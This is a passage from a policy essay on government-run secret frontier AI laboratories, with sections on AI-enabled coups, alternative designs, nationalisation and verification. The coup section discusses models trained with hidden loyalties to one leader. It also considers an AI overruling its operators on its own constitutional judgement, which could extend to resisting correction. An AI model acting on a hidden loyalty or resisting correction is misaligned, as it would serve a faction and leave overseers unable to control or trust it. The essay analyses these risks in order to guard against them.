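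An agency laboratory that simply operated alongside the existing companies would bring none of these benefits. It would alarm rivals without giving the president any new power to slow the industry.

### Who could refuse an order

Governments need many people to do anything on a large scale, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A leader who could replace soldiers, analysts and police with AI would have less reason to fear such refusals.

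*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems that replace human staff could be openly loyal to one leader. Someone could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which it would keep even when other people used it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities that matter in a coup, such as hacking, military planning and persuasion.

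A secret model that an agency trained itself could make all three easier. The agency would write the rules on whom the model obeys. Few outsiders could check the model for a hidden loyalty, and if the laboratory had automated most of its research, few insiders would be there to notice someone adding one. Classification would limit access to a small group even if nobody intended a coup. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States.

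Today's models are far from replacing an army, but an agency could use them much sooner for the surveillance and intimidation that come before arrests. FBI agents had to run their past campaigns against political groups by hand. A model could read the messages of every activist in the country and draft thousands of personal threats in a night, without the knowledge of analysts who might have objected.

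A developer could train the model to refuse to help with a seizure of power. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers rejecting illegal orders, and suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. This creates a serious problem, because safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI that has gone wrong, and an AI that overrules its commander on its own reading of the Constitution might resist correction too. A safer, narrower rule could have the model decline to help and report the request to several people, while still letting its owners switch it off or retrain it.

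The same power would be dangerous in private hands. A company's chief executive could also order staff to build a hidden loyalty into a model, and voters could not remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 because it did not trust what he told it, but he returned within days. If one company supplied the army, the police and most of the civil service, a loyalty hidden in its model would affect all of them at once.

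A state monopoly on frontier AI looks more dangerous than competition among several companies. A president already commands the army and the prosecutors, and exclusive control of a secret model would add to that power. Companies have no soldiers and normally have competitors. An agency that uses models from three companies can compare their answers and drop one that behaves strangely. If one company pulled far ahead of the others, however, its owners would pose a similar threat, and the government might be the only institution strong enough to restrain them.

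Davidson and his colleagues favour spreading access to powerful AI across several institutions and checking models for secret loyalties. An agency could do some of this for its own model by letting Congress's auditors and a second agency use and test the full version. That would help against a rogue director, but less against a president who could dismiss the heads of both agencies.

### Alternatives to a secret laboratory

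The government could get many of the benefits of public control without putting the work inside a security agency. This comparison rests on judgement, because only companies have built frontier models so far.

| Design | Secrecy | Security against spies | Legitimacy | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified agency laboratory | Very high | Probably the best of the five | Elected leaders are in charge, but voters can't see the work | Alarming, and hard to reassure |
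| Regulated companies | Moderate | Weaker, but improving with government help | Public laws apply, though private owners keep the profits and much of the power | Worrying if armies are major customers |
| Civilian public laboratory | Low | About the same as a company's, unless it isolates its models | Congress funds and questions it in public | Milder, if it stays civilian |
| Allied public-private partnership | High to outsiders, lower among allies | Strong sites, but more governments to infiltrate | Broader than one country | Reassures allies; China may see a hostile bloc |
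| International project | Low among members | Poor against members, whose own staff are inside | The broadest | Could end the race if all the major powers join |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out strict regulation of AI companies. Developers would first have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run, then submit evidence that it was safe, and eventually get permission to start. Government auditors would inspect the largest data centres, and regulators could block a release. Only companies that complied could gather enough chips for such a run. This would give officials much of the control they would have over their own laboratory, and outsiders could still test the finished products. However, officials would still have to use the models on a supplier's terms.

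A civilian laboratory would make public ownership less secretive. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially, and split each in two. Research would go to bodies like the national laboratories, under Congress, while the data centres would become something like public water or electricity utilities. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

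Their plan depends on a market collapse, but investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November. It would also put researchers on civil-service pay, which would probably drive many of them to any private laboratory that survived. In a general collapse they might have fewer places to go, so the plan is most workable under the conditions it assumes. A civilian laboratory could also become military over time. The Energy Department already uses its laboratories for both open science and nuclear weapons.

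For the most advanced models, Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or one company. A Dutch or Japanese engineer on the team could report an abuse to her own government, which an NSA employee could not do. But the allies would have to agree on how the model may be used in a war, and the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on that.

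An international project would go further. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In the race model, that would reduce the number of teams to one. But the members would need to stop anyone else from developing advanced AI, and the consortium would be an extraordinary concentration of power. Drawing staff from rival countries might make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in the AI, but it would also make the weights much easier to steal.

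### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Most people who argued about nationalisation in 2026 were more concerned with jobs and profits than with intelligence agencies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax, paid in shares, that would give the public a half stake in the large AI companies. White House officials discussed smaller stakes. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir makes Maven, so it has a lot to lose if the state takes over.

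Adam Thierer opposes every form of AI nationalisation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the company outright, from "soft" kinds such as government stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both would replace competition with political choices about which firms and technical approaches to support. To address social problems, he prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

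His argument is strong against a takeover, because nobody knows which research direction will work and a single owner would probably try fewer of them. It is weaker against an agency laboratory that operates alongside the companies, because that would add another developer. Even then, officials who both owned a model and regulated its competitors would be tempted to favour their own model.

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has long covered surveillance and the war on terror, made the opposite case at the end of October. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) writes that a handful of untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the companies' owners should get nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the legal means of nationalizing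 them.

Ackerman's strongest evidence comes from people inside the industry. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and kept working there. If such estimates are roughly right, leaving the decision to a few companies is hard to defend. His method is less convincing, because the Defense Production Act would not make the government the owner and the Constitution rules out a seizure without fair payment. The Act also gives power to the president. Ackerman fears an industry that is "embedding itself within the Security State", and a seizure under a defence law could complete that process unless Congress placed the companies under civilian control.

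### Licensing, pacing, export controls and verification

If an agency trains frontier models, the government becomes a developer as well as a regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 because it was not trusted to do both. A licensing law would face the same problem unless an independent body could refuse a licence to the NSA. A law that controlled only releases would also not cover an agency's secret model, which would never be released. According to Ackerman, a draft bill that Anthropic supports would have regulators block the release of models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A licence for training runs, as Belfield proposes, could cover secret models.

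Proposals to slow AI down face a similar gap. Companies that agree to delay their next models can check some of one another's behaviour through products and published tests, but they could not check a classified laboratory. They would have little reason to care if it was two years behind, but if it was nearly level, they might suspect the government of using the pause to overtake them. Judging by the newer race models, hidden capabilities of this kind would strain the agreement. A government that asked companies to slow down would therefore have to hold its own laboratory to the same limit and let someone the companies trusted confirm that it complied.

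Export controls restrict China's access to advanced American AI chips, partly to keep them from its military. An American military model would strengthen China's belief that the controls are meant to secure American dominance, and its resolve to make its own chips. Belfield proposes turning the controls into a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the best chips if they accepted international safeguards on AI. That treaty treats five nuclear powers differently from its other members, who have resented this for half a century. If the United States exempted its secret data centres from inspection, it would invite the same complaint, and China would demand an exemption too.

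Verification would be the hardest to combine with secrecy, though not impossible. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may fail to answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the data or the model, so an agency could in principle accept such checks without revealing secrets, though it would first have to declare the site. The method couldn't distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, and it would become less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips or across many small sites.
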